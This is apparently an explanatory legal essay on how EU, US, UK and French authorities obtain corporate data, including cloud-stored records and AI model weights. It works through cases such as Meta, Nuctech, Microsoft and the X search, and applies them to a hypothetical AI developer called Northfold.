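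The two sides argued over the terms for six months. In May 2020 the Commission issued new decisions, one for each of its two investigations, which cut the number of custodians from 58 to three. The request still involved 2,500 search terms and more than a million documents to analyse, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023). Some terms were ordinary phrases such as "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023), and Meta faced a possible fine of €8 million a day if it failed to comply.

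Meta complained that the search terms would capture autopsy reports on employees' relatives and children's school reports, according to CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat*. It sued in July 2020 in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The court's president briefly suspended the decisions while he considered whether to extend the suspension. In October he declined but ordered a special procedure for sensitive personal material, which the Commission wrote into its decisions that December.

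Under this procedure, Meta used a separate medium to send the Commission documents that contained sensitive personal data and had no connection with its business. The Commission placed them in a virtual data room, an online store with restricted access, where a few members of the investigating team could read them while Meta's lawyers watched. The lawyers could object before any document went into the case file, and a senior Commission official outside the team settled disagreements. Documents that mixed business with personal matters went to the Commission in the usual way.

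On 24 May 2023 the General Court dismissed both of Meta's cases. According to CDE Almería, the court had never examined a search-term request under Regulation 1/2003 before. The judges reviewed only the terms Meta had specifically challenged, and did not require the Commission to justify each term separately. They explained that they could strike out individual terms and leave the rest of the request in force. A company that calls the whole list too broad, without challenging specific terms, will therefore get little help from the court.

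Meta argued that it should have safeguards at least as strong as those in an inspection. A list of search terms selected the documents, and the Commission received everything that matched. Meta had not picked out the relevant material itself, as in an ordinary document demand, and its lawyers had not been present to object to what officials copied, as in an inspection. The General Court answered that it did not have to judge a request by the rules for inspections, and that Meta was adequately protected anyway because officials owed it professional secrecy and it could ask for irrelevant documents back.

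Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, agreed on 26 February 2026 when he proposed that it reject Meta's appeals. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises his opinion, the safeguards for requests are distinct from those for inspections and were sufficient here. He also thought that necessity could not depend on purely quantitative criteria. His opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December 2026. (The Commission had finished its investigation in 2024 with a fine of €797.7 million.)

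It makes sense to treat information requests and inspections differently, because a company that receives a request has time to read the material, take advice and sue before handing anything over. But that time only helps if a court can act soon enough. Meta delivered almost a million documents in August 2020, two months before the court's president ruled on its request for a suspension and nearly three years before the judgment.

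In June 2026, the General Court upheld a demand for the messages of 15 people, some of them journalists, in a merger investigation of the French media groups Vivendi and Lagardère. The demand covered personal phones that their owners had used for work at least once, and if one message in a conversation matched, it covered the whole conversation, according to Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère*. The companies have appealed.

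A request of this kind would work well on Northfold's correspondence if the Commission chose its search terms carefully. A search for the internal code name of a training run would find most of the messages about it, but a search for "loss", the engineers' word for the error that training reduces, would return far too many messages. For the compute records, the Commission could ask for the scheduler logs by date instead of using search terms. It could also request the chip inventory from the cloud provider, because Article 18 covers companies that are not under suspicion.

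### What a judge may check before an inspection

In January 1987 Hoechst, a German chemical company, turned away Commission inspectors because they had no warrant from a judge. A Frankfurt court at first refused to issue one because nobody had shown it any facts to support the Commission's suspicion, and the inspectors did not get in until April. In *Hoechst* (1989) the Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises. It recognised that companies had a right against arbitrary or disproportionate interference, and held that inspectors who met resistance needed the help of national authorities. But a national judge could not overrule the Commission on whether the inspection was needed.

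The Court of Justice observed that the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on business premises. The Strasbourg-based human rights court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Three years later, in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), it held that a search of a lawyer's office had violated the lawyer's right to respect for his home and correspondence. The police were looking for the author of an insulting letter to a judge, and their warrant put almost no limit on the documents they could look through.

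The Strasbourg court extended the protection from one man's office in *Niemietz* to company premises in *Colas Est v France* (2002). French officials had raided dozens of construction firms in 1985 and taken thousands of documents without a judge's approval, under a law that let them decide how many searches to make and how far to go. The court found the safeguards too weak.

In *Roquette Frères* (2002), six months after *Colas Est*, the Court of Justice revised its position. It held that national judges could ask the Commission to explain what it suspected, how the company to be inspected seemed to be involved and what evidence it hoped to find, but could not insist on seeing the evidence already in the Commission's file.

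Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 now contains this compromise. When the Commission asks a national judge to authorise force, the judge checks that the inspection decision is genuine and that the coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive" given the subject of the inspection. If the Commission wanted to enter Northfold's Dublin office, the judge could ask the Commission why it suspected Northfold in particular, and could refuse to let officials shut down the entire office network over a minor matter. But if Northfold's lawyer argued that a letter would have produced the same records, the judge would have to leave that question to the EU courts.

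The Commission often inspects without a judge's permission, because many national laws require it only when a company resists, and companies seldom do. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), about a bakery suspected of fixing bread prices, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an authority could inspect without prior approval if a court could fully review the facts and the law afterwards. It ruled for the bakery because the Czech courts had not examined whether the inspection was necessary.

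Germany's national railway relied on this line of cases in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015). Inspectors had been looking for evidence about the prices it charged for electricity to run trains. The Court of Justice held that they did not need a warrant, because the EU courts could review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two later inspections because the Commission had told the inspectors about an unrelated complaint against a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary before the first visit. They then found papers about that complaint. Inspectors may follow up unrelated evidence they find by accident, but nobody may brief them to look for it. Officials who came to Northfold for compute records and happened on a log of a dangerous test result could open a second inquiry, provided they had not come looking for the log.

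Courts reviewing an inspection afterwards ask whether the Commission had sufficiently serious indications of an infringement before it sent inspectors, and they occasionally rule against it. In July 2025 the EU General Court partly annulled the decision ordering an inspection of the tyre maker Michelin, as Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid?* reported. The energy-drink company Red Bull challenged its own inspection partly on the same ground and lost, in the General Court's *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2025).

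Some lawyers think this is inadequate and comes too late. In *What's Happening In Dawn Raids Across Europe?*, a review on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown points out that in Britain and most EU countries a judge considers the most intrusive raids beforehand, and argues that the Commission's exemption cannot last. The firm advises companies that face such raids, but its comparison is accurate.

In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on inspections in which Portuguese officials had taken employees' emails from companies' premises with the permission of a public prosecutor instead of a judge. According to the Court's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), it allowed this for business emails related to the inspection, as long as the law strictly limits the power and courts can fully review its use afterwards. However, officials need prior approval from a court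 or an independent administrative body to access data on phones and computers that people use for both work and private life.

The judgment concerns national authorities, but Mondaq's *Grab and Go* argues that it also raises doubts about the Commission's own practice. For Northfold, the exception could easily matter more than the rule, because its engineers in Dublin probably also use their laptops for personal tasks such as booking holidays, and the office can access the model only through those laptops.

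### Taking a copy to Brussels

Inspectors used to leave with photocopies of pages they had read. Now they often copy material before reading it, as American agents do under a criminal warrant.

In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), heard by the European Court of Human Rights, tax officials had demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The companies objected that much of it was private or had nothing to do with tax, but they handed over a backup tape, which the officials sealed until the companies' complaint was resolved. The court found no violation, by five votes to two. It reasoned that because the companies had mixed their files together, the officials did not have to rely on them to identify the relevant ones. Norwegian law also let the companies attend when officials opened the tape, and required the tax office to destroy its copy after the audit.

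The outcome was different in *Vinci Construction v France* (2015), where competition officials had seized entire mailboxes, including letters between the companies and their lawyers. The Strasbourg court objected that the companies could not see what the officials were taking during the raid, and that the judge who heard their complaint afterwards never examined the disputed documents. It did not object to the volume seized. The court held that a judge in that position must examine the documents and be able to order their return.

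Nexans, a French cable maker, challenged the Commission's method before the Court of Justice. In January 2009 inspectors copied the hard drives of several employees' computers without checking each file for relevance. They sealed the copies in envelopes and took them to Brussels, where they opened and searched them in front of Nexans's lawyers, kept the relevant documents and erased the rest. Nexans argued that the regulation allowed officials to examine records only on its premises. The Court disagreed in 2020, reasoning that a company may well suffer less disruption if inspectors finish somewhere else. But the Commission needs a good reason for moving the review, the company keeps the same rights in Brussels as it had on site, and the Commission must refund any extra costs caused by the move alone.

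Reviewing documents copied during an inspection can take a long time. After raiding Red Bull in March 2023, the Commission examined the copied documents in Brussels for about a week in June and for another month from late August, according to Slaughter and May. It later refused to refund Red Bull's legal fees, arguing that the company would have needed lawyers wherever the review took place. The General Court accepted this argument, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Antitrust investigations* (2026). EU Law Radar reports that Red Bull has appealed.

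Red Bull had also asked the General Court to order the Commission to return its copies. As Luther's *Durchsuchungen bei Red Bull* explains, the judges held that they had no jurisdiction to do so, because they can only annul a Commission decision, not order the Commission to return something. Eun Hye Kim, a competition-law scholar, told Courthouse News that the judgment might be an attempt to make wholesale copying a routine part of inspections.

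The Commission is preparing a replacement for Regulation 1/2003, with a draft due in the first half of 2027. Mayer Brown expects reviews in Brussels to become normal and the Commission to ask for preservation orders, which would forbid a company to delete data before an inspection. Such an order would suit compute logs, which a company might otherwise erase routinely. But if it covered all of Northfold's intermediate copies of its model, the company could have to store many terabytes.

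### Lawyers' letters

Legal professional privilege, the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and clients, protects some documents from both information requests and inspections. The Court of Justice recognised it in *AM & S* (1982). The communication must relate to the client's right of defence, and the lawyer must be independent and qualified to practise in a member state. If the company and the inspectors disagree about whether a document is privileged, the inspectors can put it in a sealed envelope until the dispute is settled.

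In-house lawyers do not count as independent under EU law. In a 2003 raid on the chemical group Akzo Nobel, inspectors took emails between a manager and a staff lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the emails were not privileged, because an employee depends on the company financially and, unlike an outside lawyer, cannot ignore its commercial aims. Companies have long argued that the rule discourages them from seeking written advice on how to obey the law. Mayer Brown notes that France's parliament recently gave some protection to in-house advice, but that the French competition authority may resist applying it because EU law does not protect such advice.

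Under this rule, if a staff lawyer in Dublin wrote a memo on whether Northfold had counted its training compute correctly, inspectors could read it. They might also be able to read emails from the company's general counsel in the United States, where such messages are normally privileged. The chip and software company Broadcom has challenged the Commission on nearly this point, over advice its American staff lawyers gave on American law. The General Court has yet to decide.

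Privilege has no bearing on the weights, which are not a communication with anybody.

### Two terabytes of weights

Size alone would not prevent the Commission from obtaining Northfold's weights. When the Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, the evidence included 5.2 terabytes of search results. Article 18 refers to "information" rather than documents or records, and that word is broad enough to include a file of numbers.

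Northfold would have a better objection if it argued that the request was unnecessary. Suppose the Commission suspected that Northfold's assistant steered shoppers towards a retailer that Northfold owned. The weights might help to show this, but only after someone had run the model many thousands of times, and the Commission could get the same answers by asking the assistant as a customer would. The necessity test doesn't require the Commission to choose the least intrusive method, and Rantos thought the Commission had some discretion in choosing. Still, any request must be proportionate, and Northfold could argue that demanding a second copy of its most valuable asset was disproportionate when the Commission could get the evidence in an afternoon.

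Northfold could not refuse merely because the weights are secret. In 1994 the Court of Justice held that SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had to give the Commission its gas contract with a Norwegian supplier. SEP feared that the contract would reach the Dutch state, which had a stake in a rival supplier. The Court therefore required the Commission to let SEP object, and go to court if necessary, before passing the contract to national authorities. The same protection would help Northfold, because the Commission normally shares its most important documents with those authorities, and the weights could leak from any authority that received them.

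Northfold would have to ask the General Court for a suspension at once, as Meta did. Its case would be stronger than Meta's, since the court grants suspensions to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and nobody can recall a leaked model. But the compromise that the president ordered for Meta would not be enough, because the sensitive documents left Meta's control before they went into the data room, which restricted who could read them. For weights, the data room would have to be on Northfold's own servers, with the Commission's experts working inside it. That would be an access order, which Article 18 does not authorize.

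The power to inspect fits model weights even less well than the power to request information. Article 20 lets officials examine and copy "books and other records related to the business". Northfold could argue that its weights are a product and record nothing about its business, much as the salt producers' lawyers argued about a car. The EU courts do not seem to have ruled on this question.

Even if the weights did count as records, the reasoning in *Nexans* would be hard to apply to them. Inspectors may take a hard drive to Brussels because it holds thousands of separate documents, so they can pick out the relevant ones and erase the rest. They could not sort a weights file this way, because a search term finds nothing in it and half of the file is useless without the other half. They would have to run the model, which looks more like an experiment than a continued reading of the company's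 papers. If they kept the copy too long, the General Court could not order them to return it.

The *Bernh Larsen* decision should worry Northfold most. If the company stored its logs and weights together, officials could argue, as the Norwegian tax office did, that they had to copy everything because they could not rely on Northfold to separate them. Sealing the tape in that case protected the companies from officials who might read too much, but it would offer much less protection against theft of the tape itself.

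In Dublin, inspectors would find only laptops that connect to servers in Oregon. The law firm Mayer Brown expects the Commission to claim a right to any data that its inspectors can reach from the premises. The Commission has already demanded that the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, hand over mailboxes stored on servers in China.

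## Data held on servers in another country, 2013 to 2026

An official using a laptop in Northfold's Dublin office could open a file stored in Oregon. It is hard to say whether that search happens in Ireland, where the official is, or in Oregon, where the server is. Since 2013, courts and legislatures have increasingly avoided this question by asking who controls the data or can access it, and giving much less weight to where it is stored.

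American subpoenas could already reach records held abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court in New York upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader that had refused to bring a grand jury its records from Switzerland. The company had to produce the records because it controlled them, even though they were in another country. Warrants were harder to extend abroad because they traditionally let officers search a place, and American judges generally can't authorise searches in other countries.

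### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how American authorities obtain data that a company stores for its customers. Investigators who want the contents of emails or files normally need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause, as for a criminal search. Instead of searching for the data themselves, investigators send the warrant to the provider, as they would a document demand, and the provider's staff find the account, copy it and send back the copy.

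In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued one of these warrants to Microsoft for a customer's email account, as part of a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft stored emails near the country a customer had entered when signing up, without checking whether the customer lived there. Its staff could have retrieved the emails from the United States.

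The magistrate ordered Microsoft to hand over the emails, reasoning that the warrant worked like a subpoena and that a company must produce what it controls. In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the same appeals court that had ruled against Marc Rich, disagreed. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the act did not mention data abroad. The judges decided that the act's main purpose was to protect customers' privacy. They reasoned that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails for the government, so the warrant did not reach them.

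Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but was uneasy that an American criminal could shield his emails from a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. Judges elsewhere refused to follow the decision. In a Philadelphia case in 2017, Google explained that its system moved files between data centres automatically and could split one file between several countries. Only its American staff could retrieve the data, so the Second Circuit's rule might have left no government able to obtain it.

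The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, signed that March, requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the emails, and the Court declared the case moot.

The act did not lower the standard for a warrant, and it gave providers a narrow way to object. A provider can ask a judge to cancel or change the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to conclude these agreements, while talks with the European Union moved slowly. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on the courts' older and less predictable practice of weighing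 American interests against foreign ones.

### Asking the provider or its customer

Investigators who want a company's files from the cloud can often request them from either the company or its cloud provider. In December 2017, the U.S. Justice Department advised prosecutors to go to the company unless doing so would harm the investigation. The company knows what the files are, and its lawyers can object or claim privilege. Prosecutors prefer to go to the provider if the company's managers are suspects or might delete the evidence. They can also ask a judge to forbid the provider from telling its customer. If the judge agrees, the customer has no chance to have the demand reviewed before the provider complies, and only the provider, which has much less at stake, can object.

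A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the large providers have insisted on warrants for customers' content since then. An agency that enforces civil rules can't get a warrant, so it has to send its subpoena to the customer rather than the provider.

The Stored Communications Act also complicates access to compute records. Northfold would probably have no constitutional objection if an agency asked its cloud provider for them, but the act protects customer records more than the Constitution does. With a subpoena alone, an agency can learn a customer's name, when it connected, the types of service it used and how it paid. For more detailed customer records, the agency needs the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order tied to a criminal investigation. The act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing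 to the public, and renting out chips seems to qualify.

An agency checking whether Northfold's training run had crossed a legal threshold therefore might not be able to subpoena the provider for logs showing which chips Northfold used and when. It could demand the provider's general chip inventory, which is not about any particular customer. It could also order Northfold to download its usage records and invoices from the provider, since Northfold controls its account. A new AI statute could remove this obstacle by requiring cloud companies to report the information directly.

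The act's rules on content fit model weights well because they cover files that a provider stores for a customer, including files produced by processing the customer's data. A model trained on rented chips is such a file, although Congress was thinking of businesses that sent their data to an outside computer company for processing. If intermediate copies of Northfold's model were still on the provider's machines, prosecutors with probable cause could have the provider copy them without entering a building or telling Northfold. Encryption would help only if Northfold alone held the keys, because the CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt data.

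### Production orders and British searches

European prosecutors who wanted data from another country used to go through that country's authorities, which took ten months on average by the European Commission's estimate. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let an authority in one member state send a production order in a criminal case directly to a cloud or messaging company's representative in another. Wherever it stores the data, the company must hand it over within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Companies based outside the EU that offer these services there must name a representative in the EU, and a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

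A judge must issue or approve an order for the contents of messages and files, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities in the representative's country usually receive a copy and can refuse the order on certain grounds, for example if it would plainly violate fundamental rights. A company can object that the order would force it to break the law of a non-EU country, but a court in the issuing country may uphold it anyway.

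Under the regulation, as in the Justice Department's advice, investigators seeking files that a business keeps with a cloud provider should normally address the business. They may go to the provider if they can't identify the business or if contacting it could harm the investigation. The AI Office can't use the regulation because the office does not conduct criminal proceedings.

Britain's competition authority has a simpler test for searches. Under the Competition Act 1998, officials searching a company's premises can demand any relevant electronically stored information accessible from there, in a form they can take away. If Northfold had a London office, officials would only need to show that someone there could open the file, without knowing where the company's servers were.

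British courts have been less consistent about written demands to companies abroad. *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (Batchelor, Junck and colleagues) contrasts two rulings. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its domestic powers to make KBR, an American engineering company, produce documents it kept overseas, and should have used treaties between governments instead. In 2023 the Court of Appeal let the competition authority demand documents from the German parent companies of Volkswagen and BMW, because refusing would have rewarded conspirators for organising their cartels from abroad. Fraudsters have the same incentive to operate from abroad, so the rulings differ mainly because of how the judges read the two statutes.

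### Nuctech's mailboxes in China

The leading European dispute over foreign servers concerns the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate whether money from a non-EU government has given a company an unfair advantage in Europe. The regulation's inspection powers closely follow those in competition law, and Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* lists the same maximum penalties for obstruction under both.

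From 23 to 26 April 2024, Commission officials inspected the premises of Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries. They took laptops and employees' mobile phones, according to HotNews.ro's *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing*, which retells an investigation by The New York Times. They also asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and hand them over by 27 May, when the inspection would resume. On 29 May, the subsidiaries sued in the General Court and asked its president to suspend the inspection decision and the demands in the meantime.

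The president of the General Court refused Nuctech's request on 12 August 2024. His order, *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), relied heavily on gaps in Nuctech's evidence. The subsidiaries had not explained why they could not reach the emails, and had not denied that laptops in their offices could connect to the Chinese servers. They cited a Chinese secrecy law that carries prison sentences of up to seven years, but had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused.

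He also reasoned more broadly that the Commission must be able to ask for information about conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union, because EU law applies to that conduct. Otherwise companies could escape investigation by storing their data elsewhere. The employees had used these mailboxes for their daily work in Europe. Nuctech could store its data wherever it liked, but it could not refuse access because of where the data was stored.

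This argument is persuasive about what the EU may regulate, but less so about how it may investigate. A government can often penalise conduct abroad, but international law has traditionally restricted it from gathering evidence on another state's territory. Batchelor and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, think the order may be open to challenge on this point. They also note that the order does not settle whether a subsidiary must get data from its parent company if nobody in Europe has technical access to that data. In competition inspections, they write, the Commission claims only data that the local subsidiary can access in the ordinary course of business.

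Nuctech appealed and lost again in March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the vice-president of the Court of Justice treated the risk of Chinese fines as mainly a financial loss, which rarely justifies a suspension, and found the other threatened penalties too uncertain. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025, as Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies* reported.

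The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. By then the dispute had narrowed to 21 mailboxes, according to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by Nuctech's lawyers. They stress that the company had archived the mailboxes in China before it had reason to expect an inquiry. The regulation lets inspectors see information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and the judges must decide whether this includes archives that a subsidiary could obtain only from its parent.

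Nuctech told the court that it had handed over digital information "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The judges asked whether the way Nuctech had organised its IT might undermine enforcement. Nuctech replied that the Commission should not interfere with how companies arrange their systems (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). The Commission's lawyers said that a company active in Europe must follow European rules and not hinder investigations.

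A month later, on 15 May, China's justice ministry declared that the EU's cross-border investigation of Nuctech was improper and forbade any organisation or individual to carry it out or assist it. The announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), is a few sentences long and takes effect immediately. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, added that the EU had also pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information.

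The announcement was the first under a government decree that took effect that April. Foreign companies and people who help with a forbidden measure may be put on a "malicious entity" list, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, and could then lose assets in China or the right to trade there. Chinese citizens and organisations can also sue them for losses. Law firms disagree about how strong the Nuctech measure is. Squire Patton Boggs calls it a prohibition order, but CMS uses that term only for orders to particular companies or people, which carry extra penalties. CMS has found no such orders so far. A Chinese company can ask the ministry for an exemption, though nobody has yet published an example.

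The announcement came too late to keep the mailboxes in China if Nuctech had already given them to the Commission "under duress". Otherwise, the company now faces a direct conflict between EU and Chinese law. Mei (2026) finds in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that neither legal system excuses a company because another government compelled it to disobey. An EU subsidiary with nothing in China faces little risk from a Chinese court, but Nuctech's subsidiaries have a Chinese parent.

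Geopolitechs points out that the announcement fills a gap in Nuctech's evidence, because the company no longer has to argue on its own that Chinese law prevents disclosure. The announcement probably won't change the outcome of the current case. The president noted in 2024 that judges assess an inspection decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it, and the announcement came two years later. It could matter more if the Commission tries to fine Nuctech for refusing a new demand. The Commission could also assume that any evidence Nuctech withholds is unfavourable to the company. Geopolitechs recounts that the Commission did this in trade cases where Chinese banks withheld their loan files, and that the EU courts largely supported it.

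The General Court had not ruled by mid-June and does not seem to have ruled since. On 19 August, according to CMS, China issued a similar announcement about the EU's subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com. A Chinese AI developer with a European office could expect the same treatment if the Commission asked for weights or training logs from China. Simmons & Simmons expect the Nuctech judgment to affect other fields with similar powers, including AI law. However, the words "located in the Union" limit the AI Act's inspection power, so the judgment may not settle how far that power reaches.

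### The search of X's Paris offices

On 3 February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X, the social media platform that offers the chatbot Grok. The search was part of a preliminary criminal investigation (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse*) and was unrelated to the AI Act. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of minors, spreading sexual deepfakes, denying crimes against humanity, and manipulating an automated data processing system as part of an organised group.

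The prosecutors' cybercrime unit had opened the investigation in January 2025, after a French lawmaker alleged that X's algorithms were biased. That July, X said publicly that it had refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and live data on users' posts. The investigation grew after Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, and after it generated sexual deepfakes. By February 2026 the European Commission and two British regulators were also investigating Grok, but only the prosecutors, who had criminal powers, entered an office.

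In a French preliminary investigation, the police need either the occupier's consent or a judge's permission to search. Once inside, they can use a computer on the premises to open relevant data on any other system accessible from it. This test of access is like the British one, but French law also takes location into account. If the police already know that the data is in another country, they must also respect the international agreements that apply.

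The prosecutors announced the search while it was still going on, but there seems to be no public list of what they took. They probably did not take Grok's weights, because X's AI company, xAI, trains the model in Memphis, Tennessee, and X's French company has long described itself as a commercial office. A court in Versailles tried the French company, then called Twitter France, and its director for failing to identify people who had posted abusive tweets. The defendants argued that an Irish affiliate held users' data, and the court acquitted them in 2022.

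A local office could still contain relevant evidence, such as emails with headquarters about complaints, instructions to moderators, or messages showing who knew that Grok was producing illegal images. These may matter more than the weights in a complicity case, which depends largely on what people knew and did. A laptop with a working login to internal systems could be more useful than any paper in the office, if the police were allowed to use it.

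Elon Musk, who owns X, did not attend an interview in the case on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If they did not appear when summoned, the judges could place them under formal investigation by warrant. In August, Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, calls in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

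### Northfold's data in Frankfurt and Oregon

A cloud provider in Frankfurt holds Northfold's evaluation data. An American agency could subpoena Northfold for the data, and under the *Marc Rich* rule the company would have to retrieve it from Germany and hand it over. American prosecutors with probable cause could instead send a warrant to the provider, if the provider was subject to American jurisdiction.

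The provider might then have a problem with European law. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the Union if disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, such as the law on trade secrets. The Act is milder than China's announcement because it allows disclosure without a treaty if the foreign order is specific and proportionate, and if a court can hear objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. An American warrant for the results of one named test might well qualify, but a warrant for everything in Northfold's account would be harder to defend.

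The outside experts who own the test questions are in the weakest position. They are not the provider's customers, and the provider probably doesn't know they exist. Northfold could object on their behalf, unless a judge had forbidden the provider to tell Northfold about the warrant. The experts could require Northfold by contract to warn them of any demand it receives, or keep the most sensitive questions on their own machines.

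The location of the Frankfurt server still makes a practical difference to European prosecutors. German police could search the data centre with a judge's permission and take the disks. French investigators could not, but they could send a production order to Northfold, or to the provider if contacting Northfold might harm the investigation. The Commission could demand the same data during an inspection in Dublin if the engineers there could open it.

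The scheduler logs in Oregon would be easy to obtain under a test of access, because an engineer in Dublin who can read them can also copy them. If Northfold claimed that nobody in Dublin had access, it would need to prove this with records of who could log in to which systems, the kind of evidence Nuctech failed to provide.

Someone who can open a mailbox can read and copy what is in it, but people can use a model without being able to copy its weights. An engineer in Dublin may send the model thousands of questions a day without having permission to open the weights file. If inspectors could demand only what was accessible from Dublin, they might get the model's answers but not its weights.

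Northfold could strengthen this position by letting only a few people in Oregon access the weights. Batchelor and colleagues advise companies to separate their systems in this way, and the judges in the Nuctech hearing seemed suspicious of it. But an AI company has a good reason to restrict access, which is to prevent theft. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If Northfold had adopted similar controls before any investigation began, and applied them to its American sales staff as well, the Commission would find it hard to argue that they were meant to keep inspectors out.

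The Commission could still send a request for information to Northfold's American headquarters and fine the company for refusing. The order in *Nuctech* supports the Commission's right to request information from companies outside the Union. The United States could then respond as China did. A US rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government abandoned it that May. If Washington adopted a similar rule again and refused Northfold a licence to send its weights to Brussels, the company would face the same conflict as Nuctech, though it would also have strong reasons of its own not to send the file.

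## Powers to observe an algorithm in operation, 2018 to 2026

Officials can learn a lot about an algorithm by watching it run, without receiving a copy. Since 2018, British and European legislators have given them powers to do this. Officials can use some of these powers from their own offices and others at the company's. The first British power followed a search that the regulator carried out 16 days after asking to see a company's records.

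### The search of Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in London, used data on Facebook users that the academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a personality-test app. Facebook estimated that the app had gathered data on about 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took the test. On 7 March 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, demanded access to Cambridge Analytica's records and data. The consultancy missed the deadline, according to a statement reprinted in Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018). Facebook had meanwhile hired consultants to audit Cambridge Analytica, but withdrew them at the ICO's request.

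The regulator then needed a warrant from a judge, and it waited four days for one, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches consultation on stronger regulatory action*. ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018) raised the question of what would happen to the data in the meantime. Leonard (2018) recorded in *The Information Commissioner's Office -v- SCL Elections Ltd* that he had granted the warrant late on Friday 23 March. Officers entered at eight that evening and left at three in the morning.

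Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica's London Offices Searched by U.K. Watchdog* (2018) reported that Cambridge Analytica insisted it had deleted the Facebook data and was arranging an independent audit to prove it. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) says that officers seized phones, laptops and servers, and saw passwords on Post-it notes on the office walls. At one location they found disconnected servers that someone had physically damaged. Employees confirmed that the company had tried to delete the Facebook data and that some of the "proprietary data models" it had built from the data might have survived.

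These models were much simpler than modern language models, but they raise a similar problem. A company can delete its training data and keep the model trained on it, so an inspector who looks only for the data will miss the more valuable file.

### Watching data processing in Britain

The government was already replacing the 1998 data protection law, under which a company that ignored a demand for information risked only a fine in a magistrates' court. In May 2018 the responsible minister, James (2018), in *Data Protection Bill [Lords]*, told the House of Commons how the government had strengthened the new bill in response to the investigation. The Data Protection Act 2018 took effect later that month. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's powers.

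The Act lets the regulator demand documents by sending an *information notice*. Under *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), the regulator must explain why it wants the information, and if it suspects a breach it can send a notice to anyone, including former employees. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal and normally doesn't have to answer until the appeal is over. Appeals can delay an investigation for a long time. The UK Independence Party appealed against a notice in November 2017, under the old law, lost the following July, and appealed again. In November 2018 the ICO was still waiting for its answers. The regulator can now demand information within 24 hours if it gives reasons for the urgency, though the recipient can ask a court for more time.

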